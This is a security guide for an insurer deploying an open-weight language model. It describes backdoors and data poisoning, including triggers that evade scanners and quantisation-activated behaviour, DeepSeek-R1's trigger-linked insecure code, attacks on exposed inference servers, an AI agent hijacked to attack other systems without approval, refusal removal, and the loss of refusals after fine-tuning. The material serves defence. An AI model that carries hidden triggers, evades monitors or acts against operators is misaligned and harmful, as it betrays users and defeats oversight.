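A trigger is harder to recover when it is a meaning, because no single string recurs in the poisoned examples. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried Microsoft's leak step on such a backdoor and found only weak evidence of memorisation. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known harmful action to the meaning that triggers it. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

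Haselhorst and colleagues propose a different test. They train a trusted model to imitate the suspect model's internal calculations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then look for other prompts on which the two still disagree. The ordinary prompts don't contain the trigger, so the trusted model doesn't learn the hidden behaviour, and the two models disagree noticeably on prompts close in meaning to the trigger. The method gave clues to the hidden behaviour in models from several families, and an attacker who knew about it couldn't hide the disagreement without weakening the backdoor. It requires a short training run and a collection of prompts broad enough to include some close to the trigger.

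Khilar's method compares the suspect model's weights with those of the trusted model it was fine-tuned from, without running the suspect model, and picks the token whose treatment has changed most unusually. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models, that token was part of the trigger. Khilar then simulated an attacker who knew the method and penalised the change it looks for during training. Detection fell to zero, and the backdoor worked as well as before.

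*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant some backdoors that no efficient test will find, even with access to the weights and the training data. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that this proof covers only simple networks with one layer of random weights. It does not cover the language models that operators download. Khilar adds that such proofs assume an attacker who sets the weights directly, and that backdoors planted through poisoned data may be easier to find. A scan that finds nothing therefore makes a backdoor less likely but does not rule one out, and a positive result is a reason to investigate.

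### The DeepSeek-R1 case

Researchers planted nearly all the backdoors described above. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports something similar in a widely used open-weight model. The security company gave 50 programming tasks to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights. It changed only the system prompt, adding details unrelated to the task, such as the customer's industry and location. Running each task five times with each of 121 combinations of these details took 30,250 prompts per model.

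When the prompt included no added details, 19 per cent of the code DeepSeek-R1 wrote was vulnerable. The share rose to 27.2 per cent when the system prompt described the code as being for an industrial control system based in Tibet. Mentions of Falun Gong and Uyghurs also led to significantly less secure code. The model refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 per cent of cases, sometimes after it had worked out a detailed plan for the task. CrowdStrike ran the model without any outside filter, so the refusals came from the weights.

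The exact size of the effect is uncertain. The model gave only 250 answers for each combination of details, so chance could account for part of an 8-point gap, and among 121 combinations the largest measured gaps tend to overstate the real ones. Another language model graded the code, and in a sample of 85 answers it agreed with a human on whether the code was vulnerable in 91 per cent of cases.

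CrowdStrike doesn't know the cause but thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training the model to comply may have given certain names negative associations that spread to unrelated tasks, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. The results fit a side effect better than sabotage. A planted backdoor usually works nearly every time, but these names raised an existing fault rate by less than half, and a saboteur would be unlikely to choose words that the model's critics were sure to test. Proving the cause would require DeepSeek's training data, or two otherwise identical models trained with and without the political material.

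The insurer would suffer the same damage either way. It can copy the method, which is to keep a task fixed, change a detail that shouldn't matter, such as a town or an employer, and compare the quality of the answers. A scanner that looks for a secret phrase would probably miss a shift this gradual.

### Poison in the operator's own training data

An operator that fine-tunes a model can introduce a backdoor itself. The insurer might train on 20,000 old letters, some of them from a contractor or from a shared folder that many employees can edit. Souly and colleagues found that in fine-tuning, too, an attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly changed when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

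Adding clean training data can even strengthen a hidden behaviour. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 600 requests for the name of a bird. Every request included the user name Michael, and every answer was a name that had gone out of use since the nineteenth century. When Michael then asked questions about other subjects, the model answered like someone from the nineteenth century only 8.1 per cent of the time. Adding 20,000 similar bird requests from other users, answered with modern names, raised that rate to 71.9 per cent. The rate stayed low for other user names.

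Their explanation is that the name and the task always occur together in the poisoned set, so either could account for the odd answers, and the model learns to link those answers to the task. The clean examples contain the same task without the name, so only the name can account for the odd answers. The effect also occurred with harmful behaviour. In a set of 970 examples, the rate of misaligned answers under the trigger was 6.7 per cent when all the examples were poisoned and 15.7 per cent when only a fifth were.

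A trial model trained only on the contractor's 600 letters may look harmless even if the final model, trained on all 20,000 letters, has a backdoor. The insurer therefore has to test the final model and compare its answers with those from before the fine-tuning. It should also record who supplied each example and search for names or phrases that occur only in one supplier's examples. In the experiments, the trigger was always a feature of this kind. If the insurer finds one, it can include it in test prompts and, if necessary, remove that supplier's letters and retrain the model.

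### Behaviour that appears only after quantisation

Quantisation rounds the weights, so many different full-precision models become the same quantised model. An attacker can therefore publish a model that behaves well at full precision and badly once someone quantises it. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with three models and nine GGUF formats. In one scenario, the quantised models wrote insecure code at a rate 88.7 percentage points higher than the originals.

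Quantising in-house, as the intake procedure recommends, gives no protection here, because the insurer's own conversion would activate the behaviour. Hashes don't help either, because the same file can behave differently depending on the precision at which it is loaded. *AGENTQ* (2026) describes one such file that acted as a clean agent at 16 bits and reacted to the attacker's trigger when the server loaded it at 4 bits. The problem extends to adapters, small files of extra weights that customise a model. In *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026), the attacker supplies only an adapter and leaves the trusted model untouched, so a downloaded adapter needs the same checks as a model.

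A test of the full-precision model is weak evidence of how the quantised one will behave. Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) showed this with translation models in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*. Their models never confused friend and foe in the test messages before quantisation, but did so in up to 85 per cent of cases afterwards. The outcome depended on the quantisation method as well as the number of bits, so a clean result for one 4-bit format doesn't mean another will be clean.

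The insurer should run the same prompts through the full-precision model and the exact version it will deploy, and investigate serious differences. Small differences in wording are normal. The comparison has to include tool calls, because the hidden behaviour in *SilentCall* (2026) leaves the visible answer unchanged while the agent sends out credentials. If the behaviour also needs a trigger, the comparison can still miss it.

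Repair may eventually become practical. *ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) uses the full-precision model as a reference to restore the parts of the calculation that quantisation changed most. Under one attack, four quantised models with roughly 1.5 to 3 billion weights complied with 82 to 89 per cent of harmful requests before the repair and none after it. The more compact version of the repair takes about 3 per cent more memory. Nobody has yet shown that the repair works on a model as large as the insurer's.

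### What a clean test run proves

Suppose the insurer tests its final configuration with n requests and finds no failure. Let p be the true failure rate. If the tests are independent, the probability of passing them all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 clean tests, the failure rate could still be as high as 3/3,000, or one in a thousand, which is about five failures a day at 5,000 requests a day. To lower the bound to one a day, the insurer needs 15,000 clean tests, or three days' worth of requests. A single failure in 3,000 tests raises the bound to about eight a day.

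Microsoft's scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but by the same arithmetic its false-positive rate could still be as high as 21 per cent. That figure comes from the exact formula, because 13 models are too few for the approximation.

The rule holds only if the tests are a random sample of the requests the model will get, and if the insurer recognises every failure. A hundred rewordings of one question don't count as a hundred independent tests. If an automatic checker misses a wrong answer, the bound will be too low.

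An attacker breaks the first condition. Suppose a backdoor reacts to a phrase that appears by chance in one of every 10 million requests. The probability that 3,000 random tests include it is 0.03 per cent, so the insurer will almost certainly see no failures. The bound of one in a thousand is then correct for ordinary traffic, where the true rate is far lower. But an attacker who knows the phrase can put it in a letter to the insurer, and the failure rate for that letter may be close to 100 per cent. More random tests hardly change this, because they only bound the average failure rate over ordinary requests, and the attacker chooses which request to send.

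### Accept, restrict or reject

The insurer should set its limits before testing, or it will be tempted to explain away a bad result. For each kind of serious failure, it decides how many it can tolerate a day and divides that number by 5,000 to get a rate. It then divides 3 by that rate to get the minimum number of tests to run.

| Decision | Condition | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | Any one of these: a signature fails without explanation; a scan finds a phrase that reliably causes harmful behaviour; the quantised model does something serious that the original does not; failures exceed the limit. | The model doesn't enter production. The insurer keeps the files for investigation and picks another model. |
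| Restrict | The tests found nothing serious, but the origin or the training data is unclear, no suitable scan exists, or outsiders can put text in front of a model that has tools. | The model only drafts. A person approves every action, and the model can reach only the data that the task requires. |
| Accept | The origin is clear, the exact deployed version has passed the planned number of tests, a scan found nothing, and other controls would catch a harmful output in time. | The model runs for the approved task only. A new version, adapter, template or quantisation format means new tests. |

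Suppose the insurer's 30-billion-weight model comes from a known developer and passes 15,000 tests and a scan. The insurer can accept it for summarising its own policies, because outsiders cannot supply a trigger and an employee can check the summary against the source. If the same model reads customers' letters and can use the email tool, it belongs in the "restrict" row. Anyone can write to an insurer and could include a trigger, so a person has to approve each email before it goes out, however many tests the model has passed.

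## Locking down the inference server

The insurer has now checked and tested its model. Most of that work is wasted if the inference server answers anyone who connects, because a stranger can then use, alter or replace the model.

### Finding every model server

The insurer can protect only the servers it knows about. Its IT department runs one official server, but an analyst may also have installed Ollama on a laptop, or a developer on a rented cloud machine, because installation takes only a few minutes. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026), a security company's account of an attack described below, warns that teams often set up model-serving software without the usual security review. Intruder, another security company, found AI systems open to the internet that their users clearly thought were internal.

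No single search finds every model server. A port is a number that identifies a service on a machine. By default, Ollama uses port 11434, vLLM uses 8000 and the gateway LiteLLM uses 4000. Scanning the internal network for these ports finds servers that accept connections from other machines, unless someone has changed the port. Device-management software also finds Ollama on laptops that accept no outside connections. Network logs show large downloads from model sites, and cloud bills show rented machines with graphics processors. Shodan and Censys, search engines for devices on the internet, show which of the insurer's public addresses respond to connections from the internet.

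The insurer should also ask its staff to report servers, and promise not to punish anyone who does. It should then assign an owner to each server it finds and add the server to the inventory, or switch it off.

### How a local service becomes public

A program that accepts network requests listens at one or more addresses. The loopback address, 127.0.0.1, exists only inside the machine, so other computers can't reach a program that listens only there. A program that listens at 0.0.0.0 accepts requests at all of the machine's IPv4 addresses, including any that are reachable from the office network or the internet.

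Ollama listens on the loopback address by default. Cornelißen (2026), in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*, explains how it becomes public anyway:

1. Someone sets OLLAMA_HOST to 0.0.0.0, often so that a colleague or a container can connect. On a rented server with a public address, this can open Ollama to the whole internet. Behind an office firewall it opens Ollama to the office network, which at the insurer still means 600 employees and any infected laptop.
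2. Someone runs Ollama in Docker, which packages software in containers. Ollama's own example publishes port 11434 on all of the host's addresses. A block in ufw, a common Linux firewall tool, doesn't help, because Docker routes the traffic around it. Publishing the port on 127.0.0.1 keeps it local, but before Docker 28.0.0 other machines on the same network segment could still get through.
3. Someone sets up a reverse proxy, a web server that accepts requests at a public address and forwards them to the local one. Ollama still listens only on loopback, but the proxy lets everyone in. The nginx example in Ollama's documentation forwards requests without asking for a login.
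4. Someone starts a tunnel such as ngrok. A program on the server opens an outgoing connection to the tunnel company, which supplies a public web address and sends visitors back along that connection. A firewall that blocks only incoming connections doesn't stop it.

Ollama's local interface has no login, so anyone who can reach it can list, run, download, copy, delete or create models. This design is reasonable when only the host machine can reach the interface, but it gives strangers an administrator's powers once the port is public. According to LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026), the maintainers have made clear that they don't plan to add authentication, so the operator has to put it in front of Ollama.

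### Why the exposure counts differ

Estimates of the number of open servers vary more than twentyfold. The largest count below comes from *Silent Brothers*, a joint project by SentinelLABS and Censys. Cornelißen reports a scan by the security company Rapid7, and *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports one by Mysterium VPN.

| Who counted | What they counted | Period | Result |
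|---|---|---|---|
| SentinelLABS and Censys | Ollama hosts seen at least once | 293 days, published January 2026 | 175,108 |
| LeakIX | Ollama servers without authentication | February 2026 | 12,269 |
| Mysterium VPN | AI endpoints of several kinds | Published September 2026 | 36,769 |
| Rapid7 | Open Ollama servers | One scan, 10 November 2026 | 7,675 |

Most of the gap between the first and last figures comes from how long each count ran. A single scan finds the servers online that day, but a count over 293 days adds up every address that responded in that time. If 1,000 home servers each get a new internet address once a month, a single scan finds 1,000 addresses and the 293-day count finds nearly 10,000. SentinelLABS saw 36 per cent of its hosts only once. It puts the persistent core at about 23,000, which is a better estimate of how many servers an attacker could rely on.

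Mysterium VPN counted several kinds of AI endpoint, so its total can't show whether Ollama exposure rose or fell. Only 2 per cent of the endpoints had an HTTP authentication gate. Some of the others may check keys inside the application, so not all of them were necessarily open to everyone.

Decoys also add to the counts of exposed servers. Security companies put fake model servers online to study attackers, and a scanner can mistake them for real ones. Rapid7 warned that exposure counts should leave out likely decoys, according to Ransomfeed's *I server Ollama esposti mostrano segni di attività non autorizzate*.

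The drop from 175,108 to 7,675 is therefore not evidence that operators have closed their servers. *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%* (Underhill, July 2026) reports that Censys compared its own scans over time and found that the number of exposed AI tools had grown by more than 60 per cent in nine months.

### Signs of outside access

Rapid7 also read the list of models on each of the 7,675 servers. On 4,209 of them (54.8 per cent), the list included names that pointed to outside access. Cornelißen gives the main types, which can overlap on one server. Markers left by scanning tools appeared on 3,091 servers, some with the server's own address in the name. Models loaded from a bare numeric address appeared on 1,817 servers, and models from free tunnels or throwaway storage sites on 1,721. Some markers dated from June had still not been removed in November.

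A model loaded from a stranger's address is fairly strong evidence that an outsider has used the server. It means the server accepted a command and could connect to the outside, and the stranger now knows both. Other model names are weaker evidence. Rapid7 found the names of well-known commercial models on 1,190 servers, but these were probably small models that someone had renamed. The owner could have done that to suit software that expects such a name.

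These findings don't prove theft. Rapid7 read the lists but didn't send requests to the models. On 55 servers, the listed names contained encoded paths to sensitive files, such as the Linux password file. This pattern resembles an attack on a flaw that Ollama fixed in version 0.1.34, but Rapid7 doesn't know which versions those servers ran or whether anyone obtained the files. A list without suspicious names doesn't prove that a server is untouched either, because an intruder can delete entries.

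On 79 per cent of the servers, the model list included at least one that runs in Ollama's cloud. If the owner had signed the server in to an Ollama account, a stranger could use the cloud models through that account at the owner's expense, without exploiting any software flaw. Rapid7 couldn't tell how many servers were signed in, and it found no successful abuse. An operator that needs only local models can turn off the cloud functions with one setting.

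### What intruders do with open servers

In late October 2026, Matt Lenhard's company Vectoral, which sells fraud detection, put 14 decoys online that imitated misconfigured Ollama, vLLM and LiteLLM servers. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) reports that they received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses in four weeks, with the first malicious request arriving within five hours.

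About three quarters of the requests were only for model lists, version numbers or health checks. Another 7.5 per cent were searches for passwords and configuration files, and 5.8 per cent were attempts to use the model. Attempts to tamper with models or administrative functions made up 0.7 per cent, or roughly 3,000 requests, some of which were attempts to replace the model. An attacker who controls a model's answers can also change the tool calls in them, and so reach the computers of the people who use the model.

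An attacker who uses a model on someone else's open server avoids the cost of running it and the risk that a hosted provider will close their account. Security researchers call the theft of access to a model "LLMjacking". *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) describes a case that Sysdig observed on 12 June, in which somebody connected an automated attack tool to an open Ollama server and used its model for about eight and a half hours. The model identified software on a target, matched it to known flaws, wrote code to exploit them and chose the next step. The tool reconnected two days later with the additions its developer had made during the first session.

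Every target Sysdig saw was on a private network, and some were practice applications that the developer had apparently built. Clark concedes that the tool may have been a legitimate research project, but using the server was still theft. The server listened on a public address and required no password, so the theft did not involve a software flaw.

Symantec's case from the same summer involves clearer criminal intent. Markovic (2026) reports in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* that the operators of an AI agent sent its complete instructions to a Symantec decoy, believing it was a real model. The agent was to look for new targets, steal databases and passwords, and install software that mines cryptocurrency, for up to 100,000 steps without a person's approval. A day later, another address sent the decoy a disguised script that installs such a miner.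 The decoy ran neither the instructions nor the script, so Symantec's evidence shows what the operators wanted but not how often they succeeded.

The insurer would notice an attacker using its server mainly through slow answers and busy graphics processors. The insurer's internet address could also appear in victims' logs if the attacker made connections from the server. If the open server can search the insurer's documents, the attacker can do serious damage without attacking anyone else. SentinelLABS points out that an outsider could get such a system to summarise an internal project.

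### The Ollama memory leak

Keeping strangers out also matters because the server software has flaws. The security company Cyera found one in Ollama that exposes other users' conversations (*Bleeding Llama*, 2026). An attacker uploads a small model file whose header specifies far more data than the file contains. When Ollama converts the file, it reads past the end and copies whatever comes next in memory into the new model. The attacker then uses Ollama's normal upload function to send that model to their own server.

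The copied memory can include prompts, system prompts and environment variables (settings that often hold passwords and keys). At the insurer, it could contain a customer's diagnosis. The intake checks on downloaded models don't prevent this attack, because the attacker supplies the file and needs no login.

Ollama fixed the flaw (CVE-2026-7482) in version 0.17.1. *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) reports that this version came out on 25 February, but that the release notes didn't present it as a security update. The flaw got its identifier on 28 April, and Cyera published its findings on 5 May. An operator who installed only updates marked as security fixes therefore had no reason to install this one for 69 days after its release.

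Cyera's advisory says that Ollama listens on all addresses by default and that about 300,000 servers are on the public internet. SentinelLABS and Cornelißen describe loopback as the default. The Docker version listens on all addresses inside its container, which may explain the difference. Operators should check the setting on each machine.

### The LiteLLM gateway flaws

An authenticated gateway is the usual way to protect a server that has no login, but the gateway can have flaws too. The LiteLLM gateway, for example, checks each caller's key against a database. Affected versions inserted the text of the key directly into the database command, so a caller could send a "key" that contained further commands, an attack called SQL injection. The attacker needed no valid key because the flaw was in the key check itself.

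MITRE's *CVE-2026-42208* (2026) describes a SQL injection flaw in the LiteLLM gateway that could let an attacker read the gateway's database, possibly change it, and access the credentials it manages. A gateway often holds keys for every model behind it, including paid accounts with outside providers. The flaw affects versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6, and version 1.83.7 fixes it. The Hacker News' *LiteLLM CVE-2026-42208 SQL Injection Exploited within 36 Hours of Disclosure* (2026) reported that attackers used the flaw within 36 hours of its disclosure.

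On 8 May, CISA added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities and set an 11 May deadline for fixing it, according to stack.watch's *SQL Injection via Authorization Header in LiteLLM Proxy (v1.81.16-1.83.6)*. In June it added a second LiteLLM flaw, CVE-2026-42271. Attackers can combine it with another weakness to run commands on the gateway without logging in, according to Vulners' *LiteLLM Flaw CVE-2026-42271 Exploited in the Wild, Chains to Unauthenticated RCE*. A gateway is still much safer than an open inference server, but the insurer should not expose it to the internet.

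### The web page that rewrote a chat template

NVIDIA's NemoClaw runs an AI agent in a sandbox so that it can't damage the computer. Itach and Luz (2026), in *Drive-By Agent Hijacking*, showed that a visit to a malicious web page could change the model behind the agent. The sandbox is a Docker container, which can't reach a program that listens only on the host's loopback address, so NemoClaw started Ollama, the model server, on 0.0.0.0, which made it listen on all of the host's network interfaces.

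That setting turned off Ollama's check for DNS rebinding. A browser normally lets a web page read responses only from the page's own site, and it identifies the site by name. In DNS rebinding, an attacker who owns the name changes the numeric address behind it after the page has loaded. The browser then sends the page's requests to Ollama on the visitor's own machine and treats them as requests to the original site. Ollama can detect the attack because the requests carry the attacker's site name instead of a local one, but it skips this check whenever it listens beyond the loopback address.

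The page now had full access to Ollama. Itach and Luz first considered adding hidden instructions to the model's built-in system prompt, but the agent's own system prompt replaces it. So they put the instructions in the chat template, which adds its text to whatever system prompt arrives. The instructions stayed in place across all later conversations, and the model's name and size looked the same. The sandbox still protected the computer, but not the code repositories, internal services and other tools that an agent may have permission to use.

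Luz tested the attack on macOS with Firefox, and nobody had reported a real attack by 25 August, according to The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026).

Accounts of the fix differ. NVIDIA's bulletin covers only Linux and lists version 0.0.25 as both affected and fixed (eSecurity Planet, *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo*, 2026). Luz told The Hacker News that version 0.0.35 fixed the flaw on macOS and Linux, and that Windows users got only a warning. Cross (2026), in *NVIDIA NemoClaw Flaw Exposes Ollama to Persistent Attack*, reports that version 0.0.106, released on 10 August, refuses to start its Ollama proxy unless Ollama listens on loopback. An operator should install that version or a later one, then check directly that Ollama listens on loopback, especially on Windows.

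### How fast attackers follow an advisory

A flaw in LMDeploy, a less common inference server, provides the best evidence on how quickly operators need to patch. LMDeploy runs models that can read images, and a request can include an image's web address. The server fetched whatever was at that address without checking where it led, so an outsider could make it connect to machines inside the operator's network.

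GitHub published the advisory on its main page on 21 April 2026 at 15:04 UTC. Sysdig had put a decoy online, and the first attack on it came 12 hours and 31 minutes later, at 03:35 UTC. In central Europe, that was from 17:04 to 05:35, when most of an office's security staff would have been at home nearly the whole time. No ready-made attack code was public, but the advisory contained enough detail for an attacker to write some.

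The attacker sent ten requests in eight minutes, trying to get the server's cloud credentials, looking for databases on the same machine, testing whether the server could connect to the internet, and trying an administrative function that had no authentication. Version 0.12.3 fixes the flaw.

This single attack on a decoy doesn't show how likely an attack on an operator's own server is. LMDeploy's developers had also posted the advisory in their own repository three days earlier, so operators who followed that page had more time. But the LiteLLM case is similar, and an insurer without a night shift can't count on installing every fix before the first attack, so it needs other barriers to protect the server until the fix is installed.

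### The hardening order

The insurer should first keep strangers out, then limit what an intruder could do, and set up regular patching to maintain these protections. It shouldn't wait to perfect one step before starting the next.

1. Set the inference server to the loopback address. This takes minutes and closes the port to every other machine. If the gateway runs on a separate machine, the server has to listen on one private address instead, and a firewall must admit only the gateway. Ollama then skips the check that stops DNS rebinding, so the firewall rule is essential.

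2. Put a gateway with authentication in front. Employees need some way in, and the gateway admits only those with a valid key. It should use an encrypted connection and accept requests only from the internal network or a VPN. The insurer must also replace any sample key from the documentation. In Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent*, an intruder used a decoy LiteLLM gateway that still accepted the default placeholder. Limits on requests per key make stolen access less useful.

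3. Allow only the routes that the applications need. A route is the part of a web address that selects a function, such as chat or model deletion. The insurer's applications need chat and embeddings, so the gateway can reject everything else. This blocks the model-creation function that both the Ollama leak and the template attack depend on. A key built into the inference server is no substitute. A test in November 2026 found that vLLM's API key left some routes open. vLLM's documentation explains that the key covers routes that begin with /v1, and the same server has others.

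4. Move the server to its own network segment. A firewall admits the gateway and one administration machine and rejects every other connection. An infected office laptop then can't go around the gateway, and an intruder on the model server can't easily reach the claims database.

5. Restrict outgoing connections to an allowlist. The server needs the internal model store, the log server and a source of updates. Without other connections, it can't load a model from a stranger's address or send stolen memory to one. GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* recommends blocking the domains that attackers use to confirm that a server can connect out. An allowlist covers these too, including new ones. The LMDeploy attacker used the ordinary chat route to make the server contact six addresses, so step 3 would not have stopped those requests. An allowlist could have blocked two of them,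 the test connection to the internet and the request for cloud credentials, provided that it also covered the cloud's internal address for credentials. The other four addresses were on the server itself. An allowlist doesn't stop connections within one machine, so any database there needs a password.

6. Run the server in a container without root rights. Root is the Linux account that may do anything. If an attacker takes over a process that runs as an ordinary user, they can change fewer files and will find it harder to break out of the container. The insurer should also make the model folder read-only, so that an intruder can't replace the weights or template. Containers share the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, and a flaw there can still let an attacker out.

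7. Remove stored credentials. The Ollama leak exposed environment variables, and the LMDeploy attacker asked for cloud credentials first. The server needs permission to read from the model store and very little else. In Amazon's cloud, Sysdig recommends requiring version 2 of the service that hands out credentials, because it demands a token that this kind of attack can't obtain. Outside keys belong in the gateway or, better, in a separate secrets store.

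8. Set a patch deadline. If an attacker could use a new flaw without a key, the insurer installs the fix within 24 hours or takes the server offline. It also installs ordinary releases every two weeks, whether or not they mention security. With that routine it would have had the Ollama fix by 11 March, nearly eight weeks before Cyera published the flaw. New server software can change a model's answers, so an engineer first runs a fixed set of prompts on the old and new versions and compares the results.

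The first two steps matter most for an operator with little time. In Sysdig's June case, either one would have kept the attack tool off the server. The two steps do much less against someone who has a valid key, so the insurer needs steps 3 to 7 even on a network it trusts.

### Checking each step from outside

A configuration file records what someone intended, which may not be what the server does. In the Docker example, the firewall tool lists the port as blocked, but the port is open. The insurer therefore has to test each control from the position of the person it is meant to stop. The first four tests need no access to the server. For the others, an administrator has to work from outside the container or start a test connection from within it.

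| Control | Test | Result if it works |
|---|---|---|
| Local address | Request Ollama's model list at /api/tags, or vLLM's at /v1/models, over a mobile connection with no VPN. Try the public IPv4 and IPv6 addresses. | No connection |
| Gateway | Send a chat request without a key, with a wrong key and with the sample key from the documentation. | Three refusals |
| Routes | Use an ordinary employee's key to call every route in the server's documentation. For creation and deletion, use a test copy of the server. | Only chat and embeddings respond |
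| Network segment | Connect to the inference server's port from an office laptop and from another server. | No connection |
| Outgoing connections | From inside the container, connect to a test address on the internet that the insurer controls, by name and by number. | No connection, and an entry in the firewall log |
| Container rights | From the host, list the user under which the server process runs, and try to write to the model folder as that user. | An ordinary user, and a refused write |
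| Credentials | List the process's environment variables. In a private cloud, request credentials from inside the container. | No passwords or keys, and no credentials |
| Patching | Compare the version that is running with the inventory and the latest security notices. | No known flaw past its deadline |

If the first test returns a model list, even an empty one, the server is open. A timeout does not prove that it is closed, because it may still be reachable through another port, a forgotten domain name, a proxy or a tunnel. The engineer therefore has to try every public name and address that the insurer owns. She should test only the insurer's own systems, and notify any cloud company that hosts them if its rules require it.

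The insurer should repeat the tests after every update, since a new container file or a colleague's quick experiment can reopen a port. It can run the first test automatically every hour. A monthly scan would be far too infrequent, because Vectoral's decoys received their first malicious request within five hours.

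## Controlling who can use and change the model

The hardening steps keep outsiders off the server, but all 600 employees have valid keys, and a few of them can replace the model. A claims handler might ask the model for a convincing invoice from a made-up physiotherapist, or look up a neighbour's medical history. An administrator might add a line to the system prompt that makes the model discourage customers from appealing. A data team might fine-tune the model on old letters without noticing that it now writes fake invoices it used to refuse.

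### Why built-in refusals don't bind the operator

Training makes a model likely to refuse harmful requests, but the model file contains no separate mechanism that enforces refusals. Anyone who holds the weights can therefore remove them. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that removing refusals from the open-weight model GLM-5.3 costs about $1,200.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, in July 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) warns that people who host an open-weight model can get around its safeguards, no matter how well the safeguards resist manipulative prompts.

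With its trained refusals intact, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests that openly stated a malicious purpose, but it never refused during 10 tasks that involved developing an attack on software step by step. An employee may therefore get help with a harmful request by presenting it as routine work, for example by asking for a sample invoice when they want a fake one. CAISI calls its results a lower bound on the risk because it tried only prompts and did not remove the refusals.

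CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, as an operator would, but tested the American models with their providers' filters switched on, so some of the difference in refusals may come from those filters.

The insurer can't stop an employee from downloading an unrestricted model at home. But that model would have no access to customers' files, the email tool or the office network, so the insurer should protect these first.

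### How ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals. After they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions and answers, it gave fully harmful answers to 31.8 per cent of 330 prohibited requests, up from 5.5 per cent. Adding 250 examples of refusals to the training data reduced this to 21.8 per cent, and adding 1,000 did not reduce it further.

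Models newer than GPT-3.5 Turbo have the same weakness. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open-weight models on harmless data alone, producing 138 versions. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests the model carried out rose by at least 10 percentage points. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose from 0.7 per cent to between 34 and 59 per cent after fine-tuning on only 1,600 examples of general instructions.

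Training on general instructions did far more damage than training on narrow tasks. Mathematics problems and medical exam questions mostly changed the rate by a few points, although the mathematics problems raised it by 23 to 35 points in one model. The insurer's letters are open-ended text, so they probably belong to the riskier kind. Two runs that differed only in their random numbers could end up as much as 26 points apart, so the insurer has to test the model again even if it repeats the same training on the same data.

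Cao and colleagues also looked for the cause. They fitted a probe, a simple formula that classifies a request as harmful or harmless from the model's internal calculations, and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, it still separated the two kinds almost perfectly in all 138. At the last token of the chat template, just before the answer begins, harmful requests had moved towards the harmless ones. In the versions with weakened refusals, the typical separation there was 38 per cent of the original, against 87 per cent in the others. Fine-tuning had not erased the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, but the distinction had less influence on the answer. (The probe shows what information is present, not whether the model uses it, so this explanation remains an interpretation.)

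Two studies come close to the insurer's situation. In *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, Choudhari and Singh trained small models on 5,000 real message pairs from a booking service's customer support. Clear refusals of harmful requests fell from 42.6 per cent to single digits, and the damage was worst when the messages contained personal data. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions. On prompts that pushed the model towards unfair lending, the share of answers that cited characteristics such as sex or religion rose from 67 to 96 per cent. A general test would have missed this change, because refusals on it fell only from 91.5 to 87.5 per cent. The 67 and 96 per cent figures would fit a set of only 24 prompts, so the exact size of the change is uncertain.

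Fine-tuning can make a model more or less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical models with the general models they came from and found that one family, UltraMedical, became consistently safer while three others became less safe. Khan, Winecoff and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning*, examined 100 models and also found unpredictable changes. A test of the original model therefore can't replace a test of the fine-tuned one. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, think that most well-meaning developers don't know they are deploying a less safe model.

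Before fine-tuning, the insurer should check whether a few sample letters in the system prompt would be enough. If they aren't, it should add harmful requests to the before-and-after comparison it already runs to look for backdoors. About 300 should be general and 100 should relate to its own business, such as requests for forged invoices or for pretexts to reject a valid claim. With 300 requests, a measured compliance rate of 10 per cent has a margin of error of about 3.4 points either way, precise enough to detect a rise of 10 points from near zero. The test should cover every language that staff use, because *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* found that fine-tuning's effect on safety depends heavily on the language of both the training and the test.

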